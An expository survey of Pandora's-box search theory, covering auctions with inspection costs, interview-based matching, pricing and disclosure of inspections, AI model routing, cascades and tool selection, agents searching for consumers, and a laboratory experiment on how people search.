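Suppose two companies want the same second-hand machine. Its value to each company could be anything from 0 to 10, like partner C's, and the two values are independent. An inspection costs 0.45, so each company has an index of 7. An organiser who controlled both companies would send one to inspect, and send the other only if the first found a value below 7. The higher of the two capped values averages 5.86, so the seller and the two companies can together gain at most 5.86 on average after inspection costs.

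In a sealed-bid auction, each company must decide whether to inspect without knowing anything about the other's result. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, both companies find it worthwhile to inspect, and the total gain is 5.77. This is 0.09 less than under Pandora's rule, because the second company inspects even when the first has found at least 7 and another inspection is not worth its cost.

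The loss can be far larger. Kleinberg and colleagues consider items that are worth a great deal to very few bidders. Suppose each of 500 bidders has a 1 per cent chance that the item is worth 100 to her, and otherwise it is worth nothing to her. An inspection costs 0.9. If the bidders inspect in turn until one of them finds 100, the total gain is about 9.9 on average. If they all have to decide at once whether to inspect, the best number of inspections is 11, and the total gain is about 0.6 on average. A twelfth inspection would add less than it costs, because one of the others may already have found 100.

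Bidders in a rising-price auction can inspect at different times, but they must pay for an inspection without knowing how high a rival will push the price. In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, half the bidders would find a modest value and a very few would find a huge one. A bidder who inspects early and stays in has probably found only the modest value, so the others cannot tell whether to stop inspecting. Once the price is high enough to show that somebody has found the huge value, it is too high for the remaining bidders to risk inspecting.

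The seller could instead approach buyers one at a time and let each newcomer try to outbid the current leader. This also fails in some cases. If most buyers are sure to find the item moderately useful and a few have a small chance of finding it very valuable, a buyer of the first kind usually becomes the leader early. The few who might value the item highly then expect a bidding war and do not inspect.

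### A price that falls until somebody buys

Kleinberg and colleagues show that a falling price avoids these problems. The seller starts very high and lowers the price continuously until somebody takes the item, a format known as a Dutch auction. At every moment, a bidder knows that she can have the item for the current price or less. She should act as follows:

1. She calculates her index.
2. She works out at what price she would buy if she already knew that the item was worth exactly her index to her, and she inspects when the price falls to that level.
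3. If the item turns out to be worth at least her index, she buys at once.
4. If it is worth less, she waits for the price at which she would buy an item that she knew to be worth that much.

In the machine example, a company that knew the machine was worth *x* to it, with *x* below 7, would buy when the price fell to *x*/2, which balances a lower price against the risk of losing the machine. A company that doesn't yet know its value inspects at a random price between 3.50 and 4.55, so that its rival cannot predict the moment and act just before it does. After inspecting, it buys immediately if the machine is worth 7 or more, but if the machine is worth 5, it waits until the price falls to 2.50.

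A bidder who follows this plan inspects only when the price is below her index, and she never turns down a value above her index. By the accounting proof, she does exactly as well as if she had known her capped value and paid nothing to learn it. The falling-price auction therefore works as it would without inspection costs, with capped values in place of values. When the bidders' odds are alike and independent, it achieves the highest possible total gain, which is 5.86 for the machine. When they are not, any equilibrium (a set of plans in which nobody can do better by changing only her own) achieves at least 63 per cent of that gain. Even if bidders get only 70 per cent of what a perfect plan would earn them, the total gain is at least half of the highest possible.

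The seller does not need to know anyone's odds. Each bidder must know her own odds and inspection cost, and have a roughly correct idea of how her rivals' odds and costs vary. She does not see whether they have inspected. Inspection must also be instantaneous, which is a strong assumption when checking a company takes weeks.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated how much the auction format matters in two markets. For the sale of start-up companies, they chose figures that roughly matched press reports, with five bidders and inspection costs averaging a third of the value. For US timber sales, they used a model that other economists had fitted to real auctions, and in that model an inspection costs about 2 per cent of the value. The table gives the share of the best possible total gain lost under each format.

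| Case | Sealed bids | Buyers approached one by one | Falling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups, main estimate | 3% | Not tested | 0.01% |
| Start-ups, two bidders | 1% | Not tested | 1% |
| Start-ups, worst case found for sealed bids (20 bidders) | 50% | Not tested | 0% |
| Timber, main estimate | 2.5% | 0.79% | 0.02% |
| Timber, inspection costing about a third of the value | 17% | 3.8% | 0.02% |

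The falling price did best nearly everywhere, but usually by only a few per cent. The timber comparison is also somewhat unfair to sealed bids, because nobody in that model could bid without inspecting first. In the start-up model bidders could bid without inspecting, and they made about half as many inspections under sealed bids as under a falling price. The seller lost more from this than the market as a whole did. In the main estimate, the sealed-bid auction's revenue was 40 per cent below the efficient benchmark.

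The auction's guarantee drops to about 32 per cent when bidders can buy without inspecting. Because the price only falls, a bidder knows the most she will have to pay, which is what she needs to know to choose between inspecting and giving up. To choose between inspecting and buying unseen, she needs to know that the price will not fall much further, and she cannot learn that from the auction.

### When both sides have to inspect

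When an employer interviews a candidate, the candidate is also inspecting the job. *Matching with Nested and Bundled Pandora Boxes* (Bowers and Waggoner, 2024) models this with two boxes for every possible pair. The employer's box holds the candidate's worth to the employer, the candidate's box holds the job's worth to the candidate, and each has its own inspection cost. A pair can form only after both boxes are open. The aim is to maximize the total value of the chosen pairs minus all inspection costs. A single planner knows the odds for every box, decides on every inspection and sees every result, so the model leaves out strategic behavior.

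Letting one side inspect first can be far better than the obvious approach of treating an interview as one box that both sides open together. Suppose an employer has one job and ten candidates. Each candidate is worth 10 to the employer with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and finding out a candidate's value costs the employer 0.1. The job is worth 1 to every candidate, but a candidate must spend 1 on inspecting it before accepting. If both sides always inspect together, each interview costs 1.1, and the best plan is to interview one candidate and hire them whatever the result, for a combined net value of 0.9. If the employer can look first, it screens candidates at 0.1 each until it finds a good one, and only that candidate inspects the job. This plan is worth 5.86. With more candidates and the odds adjusted to match, the ratio between the values of the two plans can be arbitrarily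 large.

A better approach is to treat a pair as a box inside a box and inspect it in stages. The planner inspects one side, then decides whether the other is worth inspecting. The index for each stage comes from the same backward calculation as for a partner whom the company calls before visiting. In the example, each candidate has a first index of 9.

Which side's value to inspect first can depend on who else is available. Bowers and Waggoner give an example with negative values, which are normal in job markets because most people want payment for working. In round numbers, the employer gains 1,000 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and can find out which at a cost of 1. Doing the job is as bad for the worker as losing 990, except that 1 per cent of workers would not mind it at all. Finding out whether a worker would mind costs 0.9.

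If there is only one such worker and the employer has no alternative, the employer should inspect first, which is worth 0.9, compared with 0.09 for starting with the worker. Now suppose the employer already has someone worth 10 and there are thousands of such workers. A new pair is then worthwhile only if both results are good, and such pairs cost much less to find by starting with the workers. Searching that way is worth close to 90, while starting with the employer is never worth the cost. So no fixed rule based only on one pair, or only on the separate index of each end, can guarantee any share of the best total.

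Bowers and Waggoner's own method guarantees at least a quarter of the best total. The planner picks an order of inspection for every pair at random and also considers the reverse. She works out what she would get under each by always advancing the pair with the highest current index, and uses the better one. Any plan inspects each pair in one of these two orders, so its total splits into a part that fits the random order and a part that fits the reverse. Following the indices earns at least half of what the best plan for a given order would earn. It can fall short because taking the best pair first may block two others that would have been worth more together. The best total is therefore at most twice the sum of the two results, and the better result is at least a quarter of it.

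### Matching people who have their own interests

Participants in a real market won't open boxes just because a planner tells them to. Bowers and Waggoner (2022), in *High-Welfare Matching Markets via Descending Price*, extended the falling-price auction to pairs, using an idea from Waggoner and Weyl. Each participant keeps a secret bid on every possible partner. When the falling price reaches the sum of two participants' bids on each other, the system pairs them. Each pays their own bid and gets back a quarter of the price. If one firm bids 6 and the other bids 4, they form a pair when the price reaches 10, pay 6 and 4, and each get 2.50 back.

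The refund gives people a reason to bid honestly. A participant who bids what a partner is worth to her gets a quarter of the current price, so she wants to match early, while the price is high. The most valuable pairs should also form first. Bowers and Waggoner proved that any equilibrium gives at least one eighth of the best possible total, including inspection costs, as long as no value is negative. The system does not need to know anyone's odds, and participants do not see one another's bids until they match.

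The condition rules out most job markets. If some values can be negative and everyone bids to refuse every match, no one can form a pair by changing only her own bid, so the market can get stuck with no matches. A guarantee would have to assume that two people can change their plans together. Bowers and Waggoner proved such a guarantee when everyone's values are fixed and known, but left open the case of private values.

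### How many interviews are enough?

Some markets don't use prices to match people. Hospitals and new doctors in the US rank one another, and a central programme pairs them using a method that Gale and Shapley published in 1962. Doctors propose to their favourite hospital, each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others, and rejected doctors propose to their next choice. The result is stable, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to a match they were given.

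Gale and Shapley's method assumes that everyone knows their own preferences, but people form them partly in interviews. Ashlagi, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Stable Matching with Interviews* that in sports medicine more than 23 applicants interview for each fellowship. The researchers look for a matching that is "interim stable", meaning that every matched pair has met and no other pair would both rather be together. Each side judges those it has met by the interview and everyone else by expected value.

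If all *n* applicants met all *n* posts, each would have *n* interviews. Ashlagi and colleagues proved that on the order of (log *n*)² interviews each are enough if a scheduler chooses each interview based on earlier results. If the scheduler has to fix the whole list in advance, and applicants and posts fall into clear tiers, the number is on the order of (log *n*)³. These results concern very large markets. The constants in the proof are so large that with 10,000 applicants, the guaranteed limit exceeds the 10,000 interviews each would have by meeting everyone.

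Babaioff, Gil and Romm (2026), in *Efficient Interview Scheduling for Stable Matching*, found that far fewer interviews are enough in markets where everybody looks equally good beforehand. An average of two per applicant is enough, plus some extra interviews across the whole market, whose number becomes negligible as the market grows. With 1,000 applicants and 1,000 posts, that is roughly 2,000 interviews out of a possible million. In their simulations, the average was close to two even in small markets.

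If an applicant and a post have not met, and each has a partner it thinks worse than average, they would both rather have each other, so the matching is not interim stable. The scheduler can prevent this by giving everyone on one side a partner they like better than average. Each interview has an even chance of producing one, so finding one takes two interviews on average. The difficult part of the proof shows that few applicants later lose such a partner to a rival. Some people still need many more than two interviews, since among 1,000 applicants a few will dislike nine or ten posts in a row. Babaioff and colleagues proved that no method that always guarantees interim stability can achieve an average noticeably below two. They leave open whether a constant average is possible when some people look better than others from the start.

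The scheduler in these models knows everyone's expected values and sees every interview result. She does not need to know the probability of each possible value, because interim stability does not depend on it. A matching can be interim stable even if a company with a partner worth 5 has never interviewed partner B, whose expected value is 3. Pandora's rule would have the company interview B, because B's index of 8 is higher than 5. An interim stable matching can therefore require very few interviews but miss partners who are worth interviewing despite their low expected value.

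Without a central scheduler, people can send signals of interest. Applicants for US medical training posts may send a limited number, from 5 in family medicine to 30 in orthopaedic surgery. *From signaling to interviews in random matching markets* (Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of ear, nose and throat applicants, who could each send 25 signals. In that survey, 84.4 per cent of interview offers came from programmes the applicant had signalled.

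Allman and colleagues find that if every signal leads to an interview, the side with fewer members should send the signals. If there are many more applicants than posts and the applicants signal, some applicants end up with nothing and would take any post. A hospital that has met only the people who signalled to it may prefer one of these unmatched applicants to the person it got. If the hospitals signal, each has already met its favourites. The model assumes that people know how much they like one another before the interviews, and that interviews only adjust that opinion.

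### When somebody sells the inspections

Sometimes the inspection cost is a price set by another party. A buyer pays a surveyor for a report on a house, and a recruiter pays for background checks. *Pricing Pandora's Boxes* studies a seller who controls the reports on every option and posts a price for each report.

Suppose one firm sold the only reports on partners A, B and C, and charged each partner's expected payoff: 6 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C. All three indices would be zero. The company would be just willing to buy the report on B, sign if B was worth 12, and otherwise buy the report on A and sign with A. A tiny discount on those two reports would make it choose this order. It would pay 3 + 0.75 × 6 = 7.5 on average, which equals its average payoff from the partner it signs, so its search would be worth nothing, compared with 6.556 when it paid only the cost of the checks.

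In *Pricing Pandora's Boxes*, a seller sets a price for the report on each option before anybody knows a result, and the buyer and seller work from the same odds. The paper proves that prices giving every option the same index always earn at least a quarter of the highest possible revenue. In several common cases they earn all of it. Charging the same price for every report can earn less by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of options.

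A buyer who can choose without inspecting is in a stronger position. The company could sign with A unseen and expect a payoff of 6, so it would never pay 6 for a report on A. Even so, when there are *n* identical options, the seller can find prices that give up at most 1/*n* of the best possible revenue.

### When the seller decides what a visit reveals

A car dealer can allow a test drive or refuse one. In *Information Provision in a Sequential Search Setting*, Hulko and Whitmeyer (2018) study sellers who compete on how much they let buyers learn, not on price. Each product is worth 1 to the buyer if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Before learning its product's quality, each seller commits to how much a visit will reveal. The buyer sees these policies and then searches by Pandora's rule.

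Suppose two sellers each offer a product that is good with probability 0.6, and a visit costs the buyer 0.1. If both sellers reveal everything, each has an index of 0.83 and makes the sale half the time. A seller who hides anything has a lower index, so the buyer visits the other seller first. That seller's product is good 60 per cent of the time, in which case the buyer stops there. The seller who hides information therefore makes the sale at most 40 per cent of the time, which is worse than revealing everything.

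With no inspection cost, the buyer will look at both products, and sellers no longer gain by being visited first. A seller can then show "good" slightly less often, make every bad product look faintly promising, and win the sale from a rival who admits that its product is bad, so sellers stop disclosing fully. A small inspection cost can therefore leave the buyer better off than no cost.

Sellers all disclose fully only if products are good often enough. With *n* sellers, one who hides everything is last in line and makes the sale only if all the other products are bad. If each product is good with probability *p*, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Full disclosure is stable when that probability is no more than 1/*n*, the seller's share if everyone is open. This requires *p* to be at least 0.5 with two sellers and about 0.23 with ten. Below that level, sellers vary how much they reveal.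 Au and Whitmeyer's later article on the subject, *Attraction versus Persuasion* (2023), is named after the two aims a seller has to balance.

The argument for disclosure depends on the buyer knowing, before she visits, how informative the visit will be. If she could find out only by visiting, a more open policy would not make her visit any earlier.

Sellers can also reveal information before the visit, through advertising. In *Algorithmic Information Design for Searchers with Uncertain Alternatives* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the seller commits to a rule for what the advertisement will say given the product's true worth. The buyer reads the advertisement, updates her beliefs about that worth and recalculates the index. If she then pays to inspect the product, she learns its true worth. The seller doesn't know the value of her fallback, only how likely each possible value is.

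That fallback can also represent a market of rival sellers, because the highest capped value among them affects the sale in the same way.

How much the seller should reveal depends on the buyer's fallback. Suppose the product is like partner A, worth 5 or 7 with equal probability and costing 0.5 to inspect, and the fallback is equally likely to be worth 4.8 or 6.2.

| What the advertisement says | Sales if the fallback is 4.8 | Sales if the fallback is 6.2 | Average |
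|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| The exact worth | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| "Worth 7" for 82% of the products that are, otherwise nothing | 100% | 41% | 71% |

An advertisement that gives the exact worth wins over buyers with a good fallback but puts off buyers with a poor one, who would have inspected a product of unknown worth and kept it even if it turned out to be worth 5. Under the last policy, a buyer who reads nothing still believes there is a 15 per cent chance that the product is worth 7, which is just enough to bring in the buyer whose fallback is 4.8.

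Du and colleagues give a method for checking whether a policy is optimal, and an algorithm that comes as close to the optimal policy as the seller likes. They also use the method to find an equilibrium between two competing sellers. The seller must keep to the announced policy even when he would prefer to exaggerate, an assumption usually justified by laws against false advertising.

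## How is the rule used to choose among AI models and agents?

Companies that sell access to AI models usually offer several, and the strongest can cost five times as much as a cheaper one. Sending every request to the strongest model wastes money on easy requests, while a cheap model fails on some hard ones. Model routing means choosing which model handles each request.

A router that chooses among AI models needs an estimate of how good each model's answer would be, and a careful estimate takes computing time. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) treats each model as a box and a careful estimate as its inspection. The paper measures payoffs and costs in units of one correct answer. A model's payoff is 1 for a correct answer, minus the cost of using that model. An inspection cost of 0.01 means that the user would give up one percentage point of accuracy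 to avoid the inspection.

### Cheap and costly estimates

The router always has a cheap estimate for every model. It looks up the three most similar requests in a set of past ones and averages the model's rewards on them. For the costly estimate, the researchers trained a small language model to predict the reward from more information, and they tested the method in three domains:

- **Mathematics.** The router chooses between a small model that is free to use and a larger one that costs 0.66 per answer. A correct answer from the larger model is worth only 0.34, so the router should use it only when it is likely to be right and the small one is likely to be wrong. The costly estimate reads the first 20 tokens (word fragments) of a model's reasoning.
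- **Factual questions.** The choice is between a model that answers from memory, one that searches Wikipedia and one that searches PubMed, a database of medical research. Each search costs 0.05. The costly estimate for a searching model runs the search and reads what comes back.
- **A large pool.** The router chooses among more than 100 open models, which cost more the larger they are. The costly estimate reads only the request, but with a more capable program.

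| Domain | Error of the cheap estimate | Error of the costly estimate | Costly estimates bought per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (2 models) | 0.154 | 0.096 | 0.58 |
| Factual questions (3 models) | 0.175 | 0.109 | 1.40 |
| Large pool (over 100 models) | 0.266 | 0.198 | 3.71 |

The error is the average squared gap between the estimate and the actual reward. The last column averages over a wide range of inspection costs. At August 2026 prices, the costly estimate cost about 6 times as much as the cheap one in mathematics, 1.6 times as much for the large pool and, because searches are expensive, over 7,000 times as much for factual questions.

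### How the router decides

The costly estimate is only a hint, so the payoff in the box is the model's expected reward after it. Fisch and colleagues assume that this payoff follows a bell curve whose mean μ the router predicts from the cheap estimates. If the router already has an option worth *v*, the average gain from buying the costly estimate is

(μ − v)Φ(a) + σφ(a), with a = (μ − v)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation, and φ and Φ mean the same as in the bell-curve formula for shoppers. The index is again the *v* at which this gain equals the inspection cost.

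Suppose each costly estimate costs 0.02. Model A has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and model B has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The estimate for A would improve the choice by at most 0.016 on average, which is less than it costs, so the router should never buy it. B's index is 0.73, which is above A's mean of 0.60, so the router should buy the estimate for B. It should use B if the result is above 0.60 and otherwise use A without buying its estimate. The expected payoff, after subtracting the cost of the estimate, is 0.637, compared with 0.60 for choosing A without buying any estimates.

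Because inspection is optional here, the router compares committing policies, each with at most one model in reserve. It simulates each policy 100 times and follows the best one. The researchers counted the reserve at its backup value instead of its average, which makes the router more likely to inspect when estimates take few resources. This performed slightly better.

The models' payoffs are also related, because a hard request tends to lower all of them. After each costly estimate, the router updates its predictions for the remaining models and recalculates their indices. This resembles Gergatsouli and Tzamos's method for related boxes, but the router's version is a rule of thumb with no guarantee.

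### How well the router did

The researchers scored each method by its regret plus its inspection costs. Regret is the gap between the reward from the chosen model and the reward from the model that turned out best.

| Method | Mathematics | Factual questions | Large pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap estimates only | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.393 |
| Every costly estimate | 0.128 | 0.141 | 2.356 |
| Costly estimates for close calls | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.389 |
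| Pandora's rule with a reserve | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.386 |

In mathematics, the router's regret was 0.094, close to the 0.090 from buying every estimate, and it spent 0.011 on estimates instead of 0.038. For factual questions, its regret was 0.091, compared with 0.084 from buying every estimate, and it spent about half as much.

The third method in the table gets costly estimates for models whose cheap estimates are nearly tied with the best. It did almost as well as Pandora's rule, but the researchers set its number of costly estimates to match the rule's, and the method has no way to determine that number. With only two models to choose from, as in mathematics, that number almost entirely determines the result.

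The averages also obscure how close the methods were at any one inspection cost. The router had the lowest total, or tied for it, in 19 of the 31 combinations of domain and inspection cost. In the other 12, its total was within 0.012 of the best method's, and most differences were not statistically significant. The router's advantage is that it adjusts to the inspection cost, whereas each fixed method does well at some costs and badly at others. Buying every estimate for the large pool becomes extremely expensive.

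The bell curve fitted the data only roughly. Under a bell curve, 68 per cent of payoffs fall within one standard deviation of the mean, but the actual share ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. A more flexible model of the odds fitted somewhat better but did not improve the routing.

### Specialists that assess themselves

A central router may lack the information it needs. For example, the owner of a private document collection can check whether it holds anything relevant to a request, but may not want to show the collection to the router. Fisch and colleagues therefore also tested a market in which each model, called a specialist, decides for itself whether to take a request. A platform posts a price equal to the best estimate among the other specialists. The specialist can pay the price and collect the reward, decline, or pay for an estimate of its own payoff before deciding.

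The posted price takes the place of the sure payoff, so the estimate is worth buying only at prices between the specialist's backup value and its index, which are 0.37 and 0.73 for model B from the example. The buyer should accept any lower price and decline any higher one without buying the estimate.

When the posted prices came from the other specialists' costly estimates, this rule did about as well as the better of always assessing and never assessing, across the range of costs. This held for both the specialist's own profit and the total reward.

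When the prices came from cheap estimates, the specialist's profit improved at most cost levels, but the total reward fell for factual questions and the large pool. Suppose a competitor is worth 0.6 on a request but the posted price is 0.4. A specialist worth 0.5 gains 0.1 by accepting, and the system loses 0.1 because the better model doesn't get the request. A price that is too high also does harm, because a specialist that would have been the best choice declines. A central router doesn't have this conflict, because it pays for the estimates and counts the whole reward. The test had only one specialist acting strategically, in a single round, so it does not show what happens when all the specialists do.

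### Asking several models in turn

If the answer can wait, a company can ask one model, look at its answer and then decide whether to ask another. Engineers call this a cascade. It fits Weitzman's model more closely than routing does, because opening the box means having the model write its answer, and the company can't use the answer before then.

*Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (Belloni, Chen and Wei, 2026) gives an example in which one model costs 0.5 and always gives an answer worth 1. Another costs 0.01 and gives an answer worth 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise a worthless one. A company that can ask only one model should ask the expensive one, because its expected value after costs is 0.5, compared with 0.09 for the cheap one. But the expensive model's index is 0.5 and the cheap one's is 0.9, so a company that can ask both should start with the cheap one and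 ask the expensive one only if the first answer is worthless. This plan has an expected value of 0.54 after costs.

Cascades usually start with the cheapest model, but that is a mistake if a more expensive model has a higher index. If the cheap model succeeded only one time in a hundred, its index would be 1 − 0.01/0.01 = 0, and the company should go straight to the expensive one.

A company rarely knows these odds, and they vary with the request. Like Atsidakou and colleagues, Belloni and colleagues learn each model's index directly from features of the request, without estimating all the odds. Their work differs from that earlier study in two ways. The company sees the actual reward only for the answer it uses, but it can still learn from every model's answers together, because an answer's value depends on the request and the text, not on which model wrote it.

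Second, the method is deliberately optimistic and sets each index at the top of the range that the data allow. A model that the company has rarely asked therefore gets a high index and is more likely to be asked again. If the index was too high, the new data lower it. The loss on any request is at most the amount by which the method overrated the models it asked, plus the amount by which it overrated the answer it used. Models that it did not ask add nothing to the loss, so the method does not need accurate indices for them.

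The total loss, compared with a company that knew every index, grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests. In the earlier work it grew with the number of requests to the power 5/6. Halving the average loss per request therefore takes 4 times as many requests instead of 64. The faster rate needs extra assumptions, including that every model has some chance of giving an answer better than its index. The proof also assumes that, for a given request, the models succeed or fail independently of each other. The routing tests suggest this is only roughly true.

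### How many tools to give an agent

AI agents use tools such as search engines and databases. Each tool an agent can reach adds expense, takes up its working memory and may expose private data. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that chooses an agent's tools before the agent starts. Another program has already ranked the tools by relevance, so this one only has to decide how many of the top-ranked tools to include.

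Unlike in Pandora's problem, the program sees no results before it stops, and the tools complement one another. A task that needs three tools is worth nothing with two, whereas Pandora needs only one good box. If each tool costs 0.12 and a finished task is worth 1, the right three tools give a net payoff of 0.64, and any two of them give −0.24.

Looking one tool ahead can fail when two tools are missing, because adding either one alone achieves nothing. The method takes past tasks whose required tools are known and compares the payoff from stopping at each point in the list with the best payoff available further down. It then trains a simple statistical model to predict when stopping is better. Training gives more weight to mistakes that affect the payoff more.

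When tools differ in cost, an agent can't choose among them by relevance score alone. Suppose each tool adds value separately. One adds 0.5 at a cost of 4 units, and another adds 0.3 at a cost of 1 unit. If a unit of cost is worth 0.2, the agent should get only the second tool, although the first has the higher score.

The tests covered 1,343 tasks in five domains. On 67 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop, with equal costs, the best number of tools per task ranged from three to seven. Giving every task the same number of tools earned at most 0.300. The method earned 0.400, and a plain cut-off on the relevance score earned 0.376, which was not clearly worse. A program that knew the required tools in advance would have earned 0.513 from the same ranking. The method's advantage over such cut-offs was larger when tools differed in cost or when costs were high.

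In a live test on the shop tasks, agents got an average of 4.4 of the seven information tools, a reduction of 37 per cent. They completed 67 per cent of the tasks, compared with 58 per cent for agents with all seven tools, but this difference was not statistically significant.

### Can a language model weigh the costs itself?

In these systems, a separate program does the calculation. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a language model can do it, using a game with three boxes, exactly one of which holds a prize worth 1. The model can check a box or end the game by guessing one. Each check multiplies the final reward by a known factor between 0 and 1. Weitzman's rule does not apply directly because the model can guess a box it hasn't checked, and because checking one box changes the odds for the others.

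Their rule is to guess when the likeliest box has a probability above the factor, and otherwise to check that box. This is right when two boxes are left, but with three it can lead to checking when guessing would be better. If the chances are 50, 25 and 25 per cent and the factor is 0.55, the rule is to check first, which earns 0.43 on average, while guessing at once earns 0.5.

The researchers ran 100 games with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

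| What the model had | Games that matched the reference plan | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the odds nor time to reason | 11% | 0.441 |
| Time to reason, but not the odds | 23% | 0.476 |
| The odds, but no time to reason | 20% | 0.436 |
| Both | 94% | 0.625 |
| The reference plan | 100% | 0.649 |

The model could hardly have matched the plan without knowing the odds, so the 23 per cent is weak evidence about its reasoning. The comparison between 20 and 94 per cent is more informative, because the model had the same information in both cases and differed only in whether it reasoned before acting. In one game the middle box had a 68 per cent chance of holding the prize, and each check cut the reward to a fifth of its previous value. Without reasoning, the model checked the least likely box and then the middle one, which left the prize worth only 0.04.

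Outside games, the model is not given the odds. In a second test, it had to decide whether to answer a factual question from memory or search first at a cost. Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was, then corrected its stated confidence using its past record, because its own estimates were badly off. Giving it the corrected estimate raised the average reward from 0.283 to 0.293. In a third test, the model had to read data files of unknown format and could check the format before running its code. Training it on the task raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but it still always ran a check first, whatever the costs. Training it with estimated odds raised the reward to 0.268, and the model then adjusted to the costs.

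These gains are much smaller than those in the game, and they depend on the quality of the odds. The reward fell to 0.203 when the researchers supplied odds that were confidently wrong, and it was 0.251 with odds that treated every format as equally likely.

### Agents that search for consumers

An agent can also search for a supplier on a consumer's behalf. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of hiring a caterer. The agent can ask whether the caterer is free on the date and can cook for a guest with an allergy. Each question has a cost, and a single "no" rules the caterer out. The consumer learns other things, such as how the food tastes, only after buying. The agent must finish all the questions before it can hire anyone.

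Suppose a suitable caterer is worth 100 to the consumer and charges 40. Asking about the menu costs 1, and the answer is yes half the time. Asking about the date costs 2, and the answer is yes 80 per cent of the time. The food is good 90 per cent of the time, so a caterer who passes both checks is worth 90 − 40 = 50 on average. The agent asks about the date only if the menu is suitable, so it spends 2 on average per caterer. Since 40 per cent of caterers pass, the index is 50 − 2/0.4 = 45.

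The agent may switch caterers after any answer, but Lucier and colleagues proved that it never needs to leave one whose answers have all been "yes". The best policy is to take the caterers in order of index, question each one until an answer is "no", and hire the first who answers "yes" to every question. A "yes" only raises a caterer's index, so the agent has no reason to switch.

The problem is harder when later consumers learn from earlier searches. Each consumer searches for her own benefit, so nobody checks an unpromising firm just to inform others. If early results make a firm's index negative for every consumer, nobody checks it again, and consumers never learn whether those results were bad luck. The learning algorithm in a cascade avoids this trap by using optimistic estimates for models it has rarely tried. Lucier and colleagues proved that in the long run consumers either learn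 a firm's true odds or permanently stop checking it.

Lower search costs make such mistakes rarer. Suppose the consumer who most wants a suitable caterer would gain 50 from finding one, a single check costs 10, and consumers start with no idea how likely a caterer is to be suitable. They give up on a caterer after three failures in a row, when their estimate has fallen to 20 per cent. A caterer who suits half of all consumers has a one-in-eight chance of failing the first three checks. If an agent cuts the cost of a check to 2.5, consumers give up only after 18 failures in a row. The researchers proved that, at fixed prices, lower search costs never reduce the number of firms that the market learns about or consumers' long-run gains.

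Agents may also check more before buying. If the market platform shares the result of each question, more thorough checks do no harm in the long run. If it shares only whether a firm passed, more thorough checks can leave later consumers worse off, because a good firm fails more often and nobody can tell whether it failed on the menu or the date.

In simulations with 15 firms, five checks per firm and 5,000 consumers, an average of 13.3 firms were still in use at the end when the platform shared every answer, and consumers gained 0.92 on average. When the platform shared only passes and failures, the averages were 6.7 firms and 0.76. Most of the abandoned firms were ones that consumers should have kept trying. The platform can avoid this without publishing any conversations by sharing counts of how often each firm passed each check.

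These results assume that consumers report honestly, that agents act only for them, and that prices are fixed. When firms set their own prices, thorough checks can hurt consumers even if the platform shares every answer and no firm drops out. Fewer firms pass each consumer's checks, so those that do face less competition and can charge more.

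## Do people search as the rule prescribes?

When economists model competing sellers, they usually assume that customers search by Pandora's rule, and they often assume the same when estimating the cost of shopping around. A laboratory is the easiest place to test the assumption, because the experimenter sets the odds and inspection costs and can work out the best plan.

### Two boxes, a hundred rounds

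Lykopoulos, Voucharas and Xefteris (2022), in *Pandora's rules in the laboratory*, had sixty people in Cyprus choose between two boxes a hundred times. The risky box held 100 coins with probability one quarter, and the safe box held X coins with probability one half. Each box was otherwise empty. Subjects saw X, which varied between 41 and 99, at the start of each round. Opening a box cost 20 coins, paid from an allowance of 40 per round.

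Half the subjects faced obligatory inspection. The others had to open one box but could then take the other unopened.

Under obligatory inspection, the risky box has an index of 100 − 20/0.25 = 20 and the safe box an index of X − 20/0.5 = X − 40, so subjects should open the risky box first when X is below 60 and the safe box first when X is above 60. Subjects who could take the second box without inspecting it should always have opened the risky box first and, if it was empty, taken the safe one without paying again.

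| | Obligatory inspection | Second box can be taken unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Risky box opened first | 31% of rounds | 76% of rounds |
| Risky box first under the best plan | About 32% | 100% |
| Right box opened first | 74% | 76% |
| Every move right | 58% | 75% |
| Every move right, last 50 rounds | 59% | 82% |
| Average earnings, without the allowance | 15.2 coins | 29.9 coins |
| Expected earnings under the best plan | About 17.6 coins | About 31.0 coins |

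Subjects started far more cautiously when they could keep only a box they had opened, as the theory predicts. They also earned 14.7 fewer coins per round. Perfect players would have earned about 13.4 fewer, so most of the gap comes from the conditions rather than poorer play.

Always opening the safe box first would have been right in about 68 per cent of rounds, so the 74 per cent is only a little better. But subjects did respond to X. Under obligatory inspection, each extra coin in the safe box made them about 1.1 percentage points more likely to open it first. The effect was half as large in the other group, where X should have made no difference.

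Opening the wrong box first costs little. Under obligatory inspection, it loses an eighth of a coin for every coin between X and 60, so at most 4.9 coins. If subjects made this mistake equally often whatever the value of X, it lost them about half a coin per round. They fell short of the best plan by about 2.4 coins, although luck in the draws could account for a coin or so of that. Most of the shortfall therefore came after the first box. Subjects who found at least 60 coins in the safe box and opened the risky one anyway lost between 10 and 20 coins on average. Giving up after an empty safe box lost 5 coins, though a very cautious person might reasonably do so.

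Lykopoulos and colleagues required everyone to make one inspection so that both groups would face the same first choice. At these costs, that inspection was never worth paying for, because taking the safe box unseen at the outset is worth X/2, more than the best permitted plan for every X above 40. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a partial version of optional inspection, and understates the value of the full option.

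It also does not show that optional inspection is easier to get right. The best first move never changed for that group, which could have made that move easier to learn. In a further experiment with forty subjects, X stayed at 50 or at 90 throughout, and the difference in learning between the two conditions disappeared.

### Why people start with the safer option

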